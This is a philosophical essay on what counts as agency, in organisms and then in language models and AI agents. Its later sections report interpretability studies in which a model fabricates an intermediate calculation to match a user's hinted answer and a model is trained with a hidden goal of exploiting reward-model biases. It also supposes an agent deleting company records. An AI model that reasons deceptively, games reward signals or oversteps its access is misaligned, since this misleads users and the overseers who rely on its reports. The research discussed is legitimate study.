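Frankfurt calls behaviour purposive if an independent mechanism would correct it when something interfered. Purposive behaviour is an action only if the creature itself guides it. When the light fades, a mechanism widens a person's pupils by a suitable amount, but the person isn't guiding them. A creature can guide its behaviour without correcting it. A driver coasting downhill may be happy with the car's speed and direction and do nothing, but she is still guiding the car if she is ready and able to steer or brake. Davidson's climber has lost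 control of his grip through nervousness, so he isn't guiding his fingers as they open, and their opening isn't an action, whatever caused it.

Frankfurt thought that the same contrast exists in spiders. A walking spider moves its legs, but if a boy ties threads to the legs and pulls, they move without the spider moving them. An account of action therefore can't rely on abilities that spiders lack, such as forming intentions. *Mind and Reality Lecture 12* raises the objection that spiders may have intentions, citing research on spider cognition. Some jumping spiders do take long detours towards prey they can no longer see. But Frankfurt's argument needs only one creature that acts without intentions, and he could have used a simpler animal as his example.

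The spider can walk without comparing walking with anything else or predicting where it will lead, so Frankfurt's account includes behaviour that the criterion excludes. It also includes absent-minded scratching, and the batsman's stroke for as long as he can still adjust it. Very fast movements are harder for the account to accommodate. Rosenblueth and his colleagues thought that a snake gets no feedback once it has begun to strike. If so, it can't correct the strike, yet it still seems to be attacking the frog.

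A more serious difficulty is saying when guidance belongs to the creature. Nerves adjust both the spider's legs and a person's pupils, and Frankfurt gives no general test for when such guidance counts as the creature's own. The problem is worse for the thermostat, which is little more than the mechanism that corrects the room's temperature. We therefore cannot say that the guidance belongs only to a part of the thermostat and not to the whole.

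Frankfurt's view may also conflict with his earlier work on alternatives. In 1969 he described a man who decides to do something while somebody else stands ready to force him if he wavers. The man never wavers, so he seems responsible for what he does even though he couldn't have done otherwise. Ezio Di Nucci argues that this example is incompatible with the guidance view. If the other person had stepped in, the man would no longer have guided his movements, so on the guidance view he wouldn't have acted, which means he had an alternative to acting. But this is a very thin alternative, because it would have come from the other person's interference and not from any selection by the man. Even if Di Nucci is right, guidance doesn't require the kind of selection that the criterion does.

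### Burge on the whole organism

Tyler Burge's account of "primitive agency" (2009, 2010) takes an action to be functional, coordinated behaviour by the whole organism. The behaviour must come from what he calls the individual's "central behavioral capacities" and not just from subsystems. Burge offers this as a guide to his examples, not as a definition. *Agency in the Natural World* (Pollon 2019) examines his account in detail.

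Burge's examples fall into three groups. Muscle spasms, rapid eye movements and simple reflexes such as the knee jerk aren't behaviour, because they belong to a part of the organism. Shivering, coughing and a deer's freezing in the headlights are behaviour by the whole animal, but they are passive. Eating, swimming, hunting and navigating are actions, and this includes a paramecium's swimming. Burge allows that agency at this level may be only reaction, so unlike Steward he doesn't require an open future, nor does he require the organism to compare alternatives.

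Pollon's main objection is that nobody knows what the central capacities of a paramecium, which has no nervous system, are. Pollon considers the nucleus of a cell and the central nervous system of an animal as candidates, and argues that no straightforward biological reading separates what Burge counts as action from what he counts as passive behaviour. Coughing shows the problem in animals, because the brainstem, which is part of the central nervous system, coordinates it. Defining central capacities as those that represent goals would conflict with Burge's aim of giving an account that doesn't require representation. Burge's defenders could reply that the examples are right and science will eventually explain what unites them, but Pollon thinks this would make the account trivial, because no discovery could count against it.

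That last charge is a little harsh, since an unfinished account can still identify a real distinction. People distinguished acids from other liquids long before they knew what an acid was. But until someone explains what makes a capacity central, Burge's account can't help decide disputed cases.

### Agency as self-maintenance

*Defining Agency* tries to explain what makes something a whole. Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde require three things of an agent. It must distinguish itself from its surroundings, without an observer having to draw the boundary (individuality). It must at least sometimes change the conditions under which it interacts with its surroundings, which the surroundings typically don't do (interactional asymmetry). And it must do this according to its own norms, by which it can succeed or fail (normativity).

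| Case | Individual? | Source of the interaction? | Serves its own norm? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gas in a container | No | No | No |
| Cell undergoing passive osmosis | Yes | No | Yes, if this benefits the cell |
| Person with a Parkinson's tremor | Yes | Yes | No |
| Kitten kept warm by its mother | Yes | No | Yes |
| Bacterium swimming towards food | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The asymmetry condition took some work. One proposal is that an agent supplies the energy for what it does, but a gliding bird lets the wind carry it and supplies very little. Another is that an agent has more statistical influence on the interaction than its surroundings do. But someone who dives off a cliff and someone who falls off it go through nearly the same motions on the way down, with gravity in charge of both. Barandiaran and colleagues therefore look at who sets the conditions. If *S* is the state of the system and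 *E* that of its environment, then:

d*S*/d*t* = *F*(*S*, *E*)

d*E*/d*t* = *G*(*S*, *E*)

Δ*p* = *H*(*S*), during a limited period

The first two equations are symmetrical, because the system and its environment affect each other. *F* and *G* also depend on background conditions, such as whether there is ground underfoot, and *p* stands for some of these. The third equation means that the system changes *p*. When the diver pushes off, she stops interacting with solid ground and starts interacting with air and gravity. The dive can be her action even if she controls nothing during the fall. Barandiaran and colleagues admit that a modeller often has some choice about what to treat as a condition and what to treat as an ordinary variable.

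They then describe the kind of organisation that would produce all three features. An agent is a network of processes in which each depends on at least one other and supports at least one other, and each would run down in isolation. The network also alters its exchange with the environment in ways that help keep some of these processes going. A candle flame comes close to meeting the first condition, since its heat melts and vaporises wax and the burning vapour produces the heat. But it fails the second, because it does nothing to find more wax when the wax runs low. A bacterium that swims towards food meets both conditions.

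On this account, a norm comes from what a system needs in order to continue. Planets can't fail to obey gravity, but a bacterium that swims away from food is doing badly by a standard that comes from its own metabolism. The thermostat and the chess program have no such standard. The result of a chess game matters only to people, because the program will keep running whether it wins or loses.

An obvious objection is that people often act against their own survival. A woman on hunger strike is surely acting. Barandiaran and colleagues can answer that habits, social practices and patterns of brain activity may maintain themselves as metabolism does, and that the hunger striker may be keeping up a commitment even though it harms her body. Barandiaran and Rama develop this idea in *Sensorimotor teleology and goal-directedness*, which connects goals with the self-maintenance of a creature's whole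 organisation of sensing and moving. The answer is reasonable, but it makes the account harder to test, because almost anything a person does will keep some habit or commitment going.

The account also covers less bacterial behaviour than it first appears to. Barandiaran and colleagues add in a note that a subsystem doesn't count if it regulates behaviour by a fixed rule that ignores the state of the rest of the organism. The bacterium in their table swims in a way that depends on its metabolism. But *E. coli* also swims towards some chemicals it can't use as food, which suggests that part of its steering follows a fixed rule. Barandiaran and colleagues also list reflexes as an unsolved problem, because a reflex can benefit an organism while working independently of most of it.

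The account does include something like delay, since a system can regulate itself only if there is some "buffering" between a disturbance and the system's effort to compensate. This buffer is a margin of safety, like the days a person can live without food. A creature with a large buffer could still have a completely fixed response.

### How the verdicts differ

The table applies the accounts to six cases. The entries marked "unclear" are ones where the account doesn't contain enough to give an answer.

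| Case | The criterion | Frankfurt | Burge | Barandiaran and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | No | Unclear | No, since it isn't an organism | No |
| Knee jerk | No | No | No | Unclear |
| Bacterium swimming towards food | No | Unclear | Probably | Yes, if its metabolism affects its steering |
| Spider walking | Only if it compares and predicts | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Batsman's stroke | Only if he can select in advance | Yes, while he can adjust it | Yes | Yes |
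| Chess program | Yes | Unclear | No, since it isn't an organism | No |

The rival accounts handle the batsman better, because they don't need an earlier choice to explain why his stroke is an action. They differ most from the criterion on the chess program, which has an open interval, compares its moves and predicts their results, but nothing in it depends on how the game goes.

### Is a goal enough?

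Many biologists and philosophers require less than Barandiaran and colleagues do, and call an organism an agent if it can direct its behaviour towards a goal. In a draft paper, *The Deliberation Model of Organismic Agency* (2023), Hugh Desmond argues that this isn't enough, because behaviour can have a goal without the organism as a whole being its cause. A robot lawnmower steers itself around a garden, but its designer decided how it would respond to each obstacle. If natural selection gave a bacterium a mechanism for swimming towards food, the mechanism and its evolutionary history explain the swimming, and the organism as a whole adds nothing to the explanation.

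Desmond puts this as a function. Let Γ be everything the organism senses and *B* its behaviour:

*B* = *f*(Γ)

If each combination of inputs leads to exactly one behaviour, and a computer could calculate *f*, then evolution could in principle have settled every response beforehand. Desmond calls natural selection a long process of "pre-decision". He acknowledges that both conditions are big assumptions, and thinks agency begins where they fail. Sometimes an organism's inherited goals don't settle what it should do, and it has to weigh several goals and commit to one course. He compares this to symmetry breaking, and uses the swimming of *E. coli* as his example, so he doesn't reserve agency for clever animals.

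This again makes selection central, but does not require prediction. Pollon also emphasises competing needs. By day, the water flea *Daphnia* sinks into darker water, where fish are less likely to see it, and at night it rises to feed. Pollon describes such animals as moving towards the place that best meets all their needs, and proposes that this is the basic form of agency, which humans share.

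However, balancing several needs isn't enough to escape Desmond's argument. A robot lawnmower that stops cutting to recharge its battery balances two needs, but its designer decided in advance how it would do so. Breaking a symmetry isn't enough either, since a pencil balanced on its point does that when it falls. Desmond would say that the pencil doesn't weigh needs against each other. That's true, but it means the weighing matters more than the broken symmetry. And if the weighing follows a rule, evolution could have supplied that rule too.

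It is also hard to say what it means for the whole organism to cause something. Desmond and Huneman describe an approach that explains behaviour by the goals of whole organisms instead of by collections of genes or traits. But every movement has causes in particular parts. The standard account has a similar difficulty, which *Self-Movement and Natural Normativity* calls the problem of disappearing agents. If a desire and a belief cause someone's arm to rise, there can seem to be nothing left for the person to do. In *A response to ‘Biological agency’*, the science writer Philip Ball points out that a few regions of an insect's brain may start it on a journey while others supply sensory information and others move its body, and he thinks that a part can act *for* the whole.

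One way to make this more exact is to ask how much the rest of the organism can affect what the part does. A concertgoer can hold back a cough until the music gets loud, so her other activities and desires can influence the cough. She has much less influence over the kick when a doctor taps her knee, although tensing her hands would make it bigger. On this reading, coming from the whole organism is a matter of degree, and no sharp line separates what Burge calls action from what he calls passive behaviour. It also makes Desmond's worry less pressing, because even if evolution supplied every rule in an animal, the animal's present hunger, fear and surroundings still combine to determine what it does.

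### Does calling organisms agents explain anything?

DiFrisco and Gawne (2024), in *Biological agency*, reject the view that agency is found throughout the living world. On this view, every organism, with or without a nervous system, has a capacity for goal-directed and self-determining activity that physiology, development and natural selection can't explain. They conclude that the view is theoretically unsound and that current biology doesn't support it. In their view, natural selection explains the capacity for goal-directed behaviour, except in human thought, and the capacity itself explains nothing in biology.

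DiFrisco also doubts that simple organisms are agents. He told Quanta Magazine (2026) that agency is a psychological concept traditionally used for human behaviour, and that extending it to all living things risks attributing a hidden self-awareness to them.

Ball agrees that some writers on agency have claimed too much, but says that DiFrisco and Gawne make a category error by treating agency as a rival explanation. He takes it to be a phenomenon with ordinary molecular and evolutionary causes. Nobody would object to the concept of photosynthesis just because one could list the absorption of light and each transfer of electrons instead. Evolution explains why animals get hungry, but it would be odd to conclude that hunger is only an adaptation, or that nobody needs to study how it works. Knowing that foxes evolved to chase hares isn't enough to predict whether a particular fox will give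 up the chase, because that depends on how hungry and tired it is and what else it has to do.

This is a good answer to the claim that natural selection makes agency redundant, and it also applies to Desmond's argument. A thirsty man drinks because his ancestors evolved thirst, but he is still the one who drinks. However, the answer doesn't show that agency is as useful a concept as photosynthesis. Biologists can list the steps of photosynthesis and measure its rate. Ball describes a theory of how organisms set priorities and resolve conflicts between goals as something researchers might aim for, which suggests that the usefulness of agency as a concept is still unproven.

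One of Ball's examples shows the danger that worries DiFrisco and Gawne. They compare attributions of agency with the responses in a 1944 experiment by Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel, in which people described moving shapes in a film as if the shapes had purposes. In DiFrisco and Gawne's version, the shapes stand for a bacterium and a phage, a virus that infects bacteria. Ball replies that viewers of the original film weren't wrong to detect agency, because its makers designed the movements to tell a story. He then says that a phage pursues a bacterium just as a fox pursues a hare, with simpler links between sensing and moving. But phages can't pursue bacteria, because they can't swim. They drift until they bump into one.

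More constructively, DiFrisco and Gawne argue that attributing a goal is informative only if there is evidence for the goal besides the outcome the behaviour happens to have. Ball accepts this as a good point. One way to get such evidence is to test, as Kenton and colleagues do, whether a system adapts when its actions have different effects, which the fox would do and the drifting phage would not.

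### A threshold or a higher grade

Much of this disagreement would disappear if agency came in grades. Moss (2024), in *Concepts of Agency*, describes the philosopher Samir Okasha's ordering of the possible meanings of agency. The lowest covers anything whose motive force comes from inside it, the highest covers activity that expresses a prior intention, and those in between require some kind of norm. Pacherie also treats the minimal conditions for agency separately from intentional, conscious and joint action. The criterion would fit in the upper half of Okasha's range, since it requires foresight but not full intentions. The spider could then count as an agent, and a creature that compares and predicts could count as an agent of a higher grade.

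The best argument for this reading is that people act without comparing alternatives when they scratch, walk, drive home or return fast balls. A theory that denies this is wrong about the clearest examples of action. A driver who stops to consider another route was already acting, and now does so more thoughtfully. The reading also fits Mead's use of the three features as marks of intelligent conduct. Djedovic (2020), in *From Life-Like to Mind-Like Explanation*, similarly argues that cognition is one kind of natural agency, which is the capacity to act according to one's own norms. Agency would then have come before thinking and would not depend on it.

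The best argument for a threshold is that simpler accounts struggle to explain why anything is the creature's own doing. Frankfurt needs to distinguish the creature's guidance from that of a mechanism inside it, Burge needs central capacities, and Barandiaran and colleagues have to exclude subsystems that follow fixed rules. Selection offers an answer to all of them. When hunger and fear favour different actions, and a single process compares where each would lead, the result belongs to the animal because no one part could have produced it alone. In a creature without such a process, everything that happens can be described as the work of separate mechanisms, and calling the creature an agent may add little. A defender of the threshold can still count scratching as an action, because the scratcher could stop and compare, whereas a bacterium never could.

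That defence makes an action depend on a capacity that played no part in it, so the higher-grade reading is more convincing for human action. But someone with a higher grade of a skill normally has the lower grades too, as a person who can run can usually walk. The chess program meets the criterion without having any norms of its own, so by the standard of Barandiaran and colleagues it would have the higher grade of agency without the lowest. One could avoid this result by also requiring self-maintenance, but then delay, selection and anticipation would no longer be sufficient for agency.

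## Language models and AI agents

A language model is a harder case than a chess program, because people use the name for several systems that work differently. One forward pass produces probabilities for a single token. A model can also write pages of reasoning before it answers, with a new pass for every token. An AI agent is a model that runs in a loop with memory and tools, so its outputs change its later inputs. One of these systems could meet the criterion even if the others don't.

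In language models, delay, selection and anticipation all depend on training. *Transforming Agency* (Barandiaran and Almendros, 2024) illustrates training with the unfinished sentence "Elephants don't play". An untrained network might give its highest probability to "purple". A program compares this with the correct next word, "chess", and slightly changes the numbers in the network, called weights, to reduce the error. After a vast number of these changes, the network predicts well. Developers usually train it further by rewarding answers that people like. In most products, the weights then stay the same during use.

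### A single forward pass

A forward pass takes a fraction of a second, and the network receives no new text while it runs. This interval counts as delay, rather than mere lag, only if something in the pass selects. Selection doesn't require new input, since a chess program receives none while it searches.

The sampling step, which picks a token after the network's forward pass, is the easiest candidate to rule out. If the network gives "chess" a probability of 0.9, this step randomly picks "chess" nine times out of ten on average, regardless of where that token might lead. The model also still writes sensible text without any randomness, when it always takes the most probable token.

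Training is a better candidate for the source of the selection, because it made the network what it is. But training set a general policy. It did not involve comparing possible replies to a question first asked today, just as designing a chess program does not involve comparing the moves available in each later game. If the network only retrieved stored replies, all the selection would have happened before the question was asked. Whether any selection happens during the reply therefore depends on what happens inside the network during a pass.

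In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) examined Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model made by their employer, Anthropic. They built a more readable approximation of the network from 30 million "features", many of which correspond to a recognisable concept. They used it to form hypotheses about how the model reached an answer, then tested these by turning features up or down in the original model. When asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the model activated features for Texas and then features for Austin. When the researchers replaced the Texas features with California features, the model answered "Sacramento". It had therefore calculated at least part of its answer during the forward pass, although it also had a shortcut from Dallas straight to Austin.

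The model came closer to comparing alternatives and anticipating in the poetry experiment than in calculating an answer, which involves neither. The researchers gave it the first line of a couplet, which ended in "grab it", and it added a line that ended in "starving rabbit". Features for two possible endings, "rabbit" and "habit", were active at the line break, before the model had written a word of the second line. A model that improvised would have looked for a rhyme only at the end of that line.

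When the researchers suppressed "rabbit", the model wrote a different line that ended in "habit". They also injected features for "rabbit" or "green" into a random sample of 25 poems. In 70% of cases, the model ended its line with the injected word, and it usually changed the rest of the line to fit. For example, a line about a "peaceful night" became one about a meadow's "verdant green". In the original couplet, the intervention changed the last word only if the researchers made it at the line break.

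An expected word therefore affected the words before it. The "rabbit" features differ from a thermostat's dial, which sets a target without predicting anything, because the model has to find words after which "rabbit" will make sense. A thermostat doesn't have to work out how to reach its target. The model also wasn't using a stored answer like the bacterium's link from lactose to maltose, since the injected words came from outside and the model wrote new lines to fit them.

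The two candidates also look like alternatives in a selection, because suppressing one let the other take over. The experiment doesn't show how the model came to prefer "rabbit", so it isn't clear whether the model compared them. The model also anticipated its own later output, which it could do without anticipating the effects of that output, just as a guest can plan how her toast will end without considering how the other guests will react.

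The couplet also shows that if a language model anticipates, it does so over a stretch of text rather than in a single pass. The pass at the line break produces only the first word of the new line, and later passes use what it computed about the line's last word.

Lindsey and colleagues found such features in only about half of the poems they studied. Their method gave satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they published their successes. These results show that the model sometimes looks ahead, but not how often.

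Later work tested more models with simpler methods. *What's the plan?* (2026) covers 23 models with 1 to 32 billion weights, using 1,050 lines of verse and 500 questions. In the questions, looking ahead can affect the choice between "a" and "an", since a model that is going to answer "elephant" has to write "an" first. *What's the plan?* reports that, across models, pushing a model's internal activity towards a different rhyme or answer changed what it wrote.

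Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, reached a more cautious conclusion. Using a simple statistical test, they could read the coming rhyme from a model's activity at the line break in all three families of models they tried, and more clearly in larger models. They then copied activity from one run into another to see whether the output changed. Only Gemma-3-27B relied on the information at the line break to produce its rhyme.

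The two studies may be compatible. Pushing a model's activity shows that the model can respond to a signal at that point, though the push may be stronger than anything the model produces itself. Copying activity between runs comes closer to testing whether the model's own signal affects its output. A rhyme that a researcher can read but the model doesn't use is like a weather forecast on a computer that controls nothing. By that standard, most of the models Ma and Rui tested had a readable rhyme at the line break but didn't use it.

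### Writing out reasoning first

A model that reasons in writing takes longer to answer, but the extra time could still be lag. It is an open interval only if the written reasoning can change the answer. If the answer was already fixed when the model had read the question, the reasoning just delays it, as waiting three days to post a letter delays a reply that has already been decided.

Lindsey and colleagues found both kinds of interval in the same model. In one case, Claude 3.5 Haiku had to find the square root of 64 as a step in a longer problem, and the user gave a final answer they had worked out by hand. Whatever answer the user suggested, the model correctly wrote that the root was 8 and reached the correct result, though it sometimes second-guessed itself on the way.

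In the other case, the model had to find the cosine of 23,423 and multiply it by 5, and the user said they had got 4. For the user to be right, the cosine had to be 4 divided by 5, or 0.8. The model wrote 0.8 as though it had calculated the cosine. When the researchers changed the number the user suggested, the model's reasoning changed to arrive at the new one. Suppressing the features involved in dividing 4 by 5 also moved the model away from 0.8.

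The user's hint had already fixed the final answer, so the written steps were lag with respect to that answer. But the 0.8 is a good example of anticipation, because the model wrote it because of where it would lead. Whether the interval was open therefore depends on which response is being considered. The case also shows that anticipation doesn't make reasoning honest or correct.

Lindsey and colleagues call the example somewhat artificial, and they couldn't explain why the model followed the hint. A result from one older model is also weak evidence of how often newer models reason backwards. A more general test would be to change a step halfway through the model's written reasoning and let it continue. If the model reached the same answer however the step was changed, the answer didn't depend on that step.

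A model's own account of its reasoning cannot replace such a test. Claude 3.5 Haiku correctly added 36 and 59 and, when asked how, described carrying the one. But its internal features suggested that one path estimated the rough size of the sum while another worked out the last digit, and that the model then combined the two results.

When the written steps do affect the answer, selection can happen in the text. A model can list three routes to an airport, note that one has roadworks, and recommend another. Some systems make the model write several plans, evaluate each and continue with the best. This resembles Mead's inner testing of responses, except that anyone can read it. The sampling step matters more here than in a single pass, because an unlikely word near the start can send the reasoning in another direction, much as a random walk gave the door-guarding robot new actions. Sampling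 still supplies only variety, which the later steps have to judge, and Barandiaran and Almendros cite evidence that language models are not much better at judging plans than at producing them.

### Memory and tools

*Transforming Agency* compares a plain language model to the hero of the film *Memento*, who can't form new memories and relies on notes and photographs. Developers may equip an AI agent to keep similar notes in a file, break a task into steps, check its own work, search the web, run programs and exchange messages with other agents.

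Suppose someone asks an AI agent to book the cheapest train to Lyon. It searches, learns that the drivers are on strike, and books a coach instead. The interval between the request and the booking is open in the strictest sense, because new information arrives during it and changes the response without disrupting the process. The agent also gets that information by searching, which a Venus flytrap can't do while it waits for a second touch.

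It is harder to say what did the selecting. The network proposed each step, the surrounding program carried it out, and the notes from one step shaped the next. If the notes count as part of the agent, much of the selection happened inside it. Otherwise, the agent has the same problem as the man whose diary predicts his whole day. Leaving the notes out would make the agent's plans hard to explain, which is a good reason to include them.

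Long tasks also test whether an agent can correct itself. Barandiaran and Almendros warn that mistakes pile up when nobody is supervising the agent, and imagine one that gets 98% of a cake recipe right but puts the mixture in the fridge with eggshells in it. If an agent got each step right 98% of the time and never repaired a mistake, it would complete 50 steps without error only about 36% of the time. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026), METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, estimates that the tasks Claude Mythos Preview completes half the time would take a skilled human at least 16 hours, the most its tests can reliably measure. An agent that completes tasks this long must make very few mistakes or repair many of them.

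### Using the abilities it has

Completing a task shows ability, but a system may be able to do more towards a goal than it does. Tom Everitt and colleagues tried to separate the two in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*. They define goal-directedness as a share of what a model could have achieved:

goal-directedness = (actual result − random result) ÷ (result with full use of its abilities − random result)

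In one task, a model had to build the tallest possible tower from two of several blocks. It could measure each block as often as it liked, but every measurement was off by a random amount. The researchers first tested how well the model could estimate the height of a single block, then simulated how tall a tower it would build if it measured just as carefully in the larger task. If random towers average 15 centimetres, the simulated tower is 18, and the model builds one of 17, its goal-directedness is (17 − 15) ÷ (18 − 15), or about 0.67.

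Everitt and colleagues tested eight models in March and April 2025. Most scored below 1 on some tasks, especially those that required gathering information. Every model measured the blocks less often when measuring was only the first step of a larger task. Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote that it should probably measure each block several times, but it moved on after measuring each one only once.

Telling a model to "really go for it" helped, but not enough to close the gap. Two of the models did very well on another task, in which random actions replaced one in five of their own and irrelevant text from Wikipedia sometimes interrupted them. Ferrero expects an agent with a goal to adjust when something gets in the way.

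A low score is weak evidence against agency, because people also do tasks less carefully than they could. The researchers note that developers may have trained the models to be brief, which could conflict with careful measuring. The test covers only the goal in the instructions, so it would miss a goal that the model acquired in training. It also provides little evidence about newer systems, because models that reason at length kept inventing the results of their own actions and the researchers couldn't test them systematically.

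### Expected approval

Performance also does not show which goal a system has. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) points out that a system with an unwanted goal may behave well because good behaviour serves that goal. Identifying the goal requires examining what drives the behaviour.

Lindsey and colleagues did this with a model that other researchers had given a hidden goal. Those researchers first trained the model on text that included invented reports about the biases of reward models, the programs that score a language model's answers during training. According to these reports, reward models give higher scores to recipes that contain chocolate and to poems that end with a verse about the poem itself. They then trained the model to follow some of the biases but not others.

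The model also became more likely to follow the biases it had never practised, and even new ones that appeared only in the text of a conversation. For example, it often added a verse about the poem. Suppressing the features for reward-model biases reduced its probability of starting such a verse from about 48% to 12%.

Kenton and colleagues require an agent to adapt when the effects of its actions change, and the predicting heater couldn't do this. A language model can read that a different kind of answer now earns approval, and this one changed its answers accordingly. Its weights didn't change, so one could object that its policy stayed the same and it only applied a fixed rule to new text. But by that reasoning, a person who reads a notice doesn't adapt either, because she also responds through habits of understanding she already had.

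The case is still not a clear example of acting for the sake of an effect, because no reward model was scoring the answers in these conversations, and the features may represent the topic of biases without any expectation of a score. The model recommended chocolate as a soup ingredient mainly because of a direct link from recipes to chocolate, which looks more like a habit than an attempt to get a higher score. The features for reward-model biases contributed less, though suppressing them was enough to change the answer to "vegetables".

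### A bounded intelligence

In *Pour une apologie critique de l’agentivité algorithmique*, Jaton and Lenglet use Bergson's later work to defend algorithms against their critics while setting a limit to what algorithms can do. They describe an algorithm as an approximation of the rule connecting inputs to outputs in a set of reference data. A simple example is a program that finds the straight line that best fits a set of points. Finding the line takes disciplined concentration on one problem, and using it for a new point relates that point to what the program already has. Jaton and Lenglet count both as intelligence in Bergson's sense, though without will or awareness.

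Jaton and Lenglet conclude that algorithms can't deal with what is fluid or indeterminate, because they depend on predefined elements. They base this limit on Bergson's contrast between intelligence, which divides and orders things, and intuition, which grasps life as it changes. Their example is a face-recognition program that fails on a distorted or oddly lit picture.

If "indeterminate" means unfamiliar or ambiguous, the claim is a prediction about performance, and the evidence from language models counts against a strict version of it. Claude 3.5 Haiku wrote new lines around words that researchers had forced on it, and people use such models largely for requests that nobody defined in advance. The models fail on some unusual inputs, but so do people. If "indeterminate" refers to a future that nothing has yet settled, as it does when Bergson calls a living body a centre of indetermination,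 no test of performance could confirm or refute the claim. The claim would also need an argument that living things face such a future and computers don't.

Jaton and Lenglet attribute agency to algorithms in an undemanding sense, as the capacity to make a difference in a community, which is close to Latour's definition of an actor. Language models have this capacity, but so do simple objects such as speed bumps.

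### No self to maintain

Barandiaran and Almendros deny that language models are autonomous agents. They apply the three conditions from *Defining Agency*, with different results for each.

| Condition | Why a language model fails it | What changes with memory and tools |
|---|---|---|
| Individuality | Its own activity doesn't produce it, or even directly affect it | Its notes and files change with what it does, but people still make and run it |
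| Interactional asymmetry | It fails in part, because it isn't the lasting source of the interaction | It can take many steps without a new prompt |
| Normativity | It doesn't generate its own goals | It can set itself smaller goals in the service of a given one |

Barandiaran and Almendros's point about asymmetry was strongest for the chatbots of 2023, which stopped after every reply. It is weaker now that an agent can work for hours on a single instruction. Somebody still has to give that instruction, but a plumber who comes when a customer calls is still an agent. They also thought that language models would find it very hard to take future tokens into account. The experiments with rhymes show that some models do so, at least over the length of a line.

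None of this affects their main argument, which is about norms that come from self-maintenance. An AI agent doesn't decay when it fails at a task, as a bacterium does when it swims away from food. The agent may have a goal, as the model with the hidden goal arguably did, but that goal doesn't help maintain the model. No result about planning could answer this argument, because one would have to show that agency doesn't require such norms, or build a system whose existence depended on what it did.

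They call a language model a "library-that-talks", but they don't consider it trivial. It can carry out tasks that have a purpose without having purposes of its own, and they think people who write with it may form intentions jointly with it. This describes a model finishing someone's sentence well. It fits less well when an agent finds that the trains are on strike and books a coach instead, because the agent has changed its plan, which a library doesn't do.

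### Learning from rewards

The philosopher Patrick Butlin reaches a more favourable conclusion in *Reinforcement Learning and Artificial Agency* (2024), arguing that programs which learn from rewards by interacting with their surroundings meet plausible conditions for a minimal kind of agency. He thinks those that also use a model of their surroundings to search through possible futures can act for reasons. The simplest door-guarding robot would have only minimal agency, while a program that searches with a model has much of what the criterion requires.

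Developers train many language models with rewards, but the finished models are not necessarily agents in Butlin's minimal sense. A model whose weights no longer change is like the robot after someone has switched off its learning. It can still adapt within a conversation or task. An AI agent that tries a command, reads the error message and tries another is learning from results, though it stores what it learns in its notes rather than its weights. Butlin's argument therefore applies most clearly to a model during training, and to a finished one only if learning within a conversation or task is enough for agency.

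A defender of norms can also ask whose reward it is. Clémence Bergerot, who studies reinforcement learning, raised this problem at a symposium in May 2026. According to Christophe Facal's summary in *Comparative Perspectives on Agency* (2026), she finds rudimentary forms of identity, influence and goal-directedness in these programs, but notes that designers specify the goals from outside. Evolution also gave animals many of their goals, so an outside origin can't be the whole objection. The remaining difference is whether anything goes better or worse for the system itself.

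### Two vocabularies

The symposium, held by the Canadian AI consortium IVADO, was about whether philosophers and computer scientists mean the same thing by "agent". Its speakers set very different standards for what counts as an agent.

| Speaker | What agency involves | Verdict on present AI |
|---|---|---|
| Hugo Cossette-Lefebvre | Interacting, adapting and pursuing ends of one's own | It does the first two |
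| Jeff Sebo | Three levels: minimal, intentional and rational | Ask about particular capacities instead |
| Tegan Maharaj | A matter of degree, shown by goals, long-term planning, direct impact and flexibility | Increasingly agentic |
| Anandi Hattiangadi | Beliefs, desires and intentions | Language models are not agents |
| Xabier Barandiaran | Individuality, asymmetry and norms | Intelligence without agency |

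Some of these disagreements are about what words mean. When an engineer calls a program an agent because it uses tools to complete tasks, and Cossette-Lefebvre says it has no ends of its own, both can be right. Maharaj recommends that researchers say how they are using such terms, and Sebo's levels are one way to do this. An AI agent that books travel plausibly has agency at the minimal level, which involves goal-directed behaviour and adaptation. The intentional level would require beliefs and desires.

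Hattiangadi's disagreement is substantive. She argues that language models have no beliefs, desires or intentions, because they are statistical systems that reproduce patterns in text, and that behaving like an agent doesn't show that a system has an agent's capacities. The second point is right, and it is a good reason to examine a system's internal workings. In the experiments on Claude 3.5 Haiku, researchers did this and found representations of later words that influenced the model's choice of earlier words. A system can plan even though it learned from statistical patterns, just as animals get hungry even though they are products of natural selection.

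These findings don't establish that the model intends to write "rabbit". Philosophers usually hold that an intention involves some commitment and fits with a person's other plans. The "rabbit" features lasted for one line, and the model stopped using them as soon as researchers suppressed them. An AI agent's written plan is a better candidate for an intention, because it can last for hours and constrain many later steps. But such a plan doesn't always guide what the agent does, as the Gemini model that ignored its own advice shows.

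### Consciousness and responsibility

The criterion does not mention consciousness, so an AI agent could meet it without feeling anything. A conscious being who felt pain but could do nothing about it would fail the criterion. Patricia Gautrin observed at the symposium that if moral agency requires subjective experience, even a highly sophisticated AI system may not be a moral agent. Subjective experience would then be a further condition for *moral* agency. The rhyme experiments and the block towers are not evidence about experience, because one could describe all their results without mentioning it.

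Responsibility requires more than agency. A two-year-old who pours milk into a piano has acted, and may have looked forward to the result, but nobody holds the child responsible as they would an adult. Marion Korosec-Serfaty argued at the symposium that human professional judgement involves not only reaching a suitable decision but being able to justify and defend it. An AI agent can produce a justification, but the cosine example shows that this may not be the real reason for its decision.

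If an AI agent deletes a company's records while tidying files, the company will want to know who gave it access and who should have checked its work. The company can ask these questions whether or not the deletion was an action. Calling the system an agent doesn't excuse the people who set it up, since employees are undoubtedly agents and an employer can still be liable for what they do.
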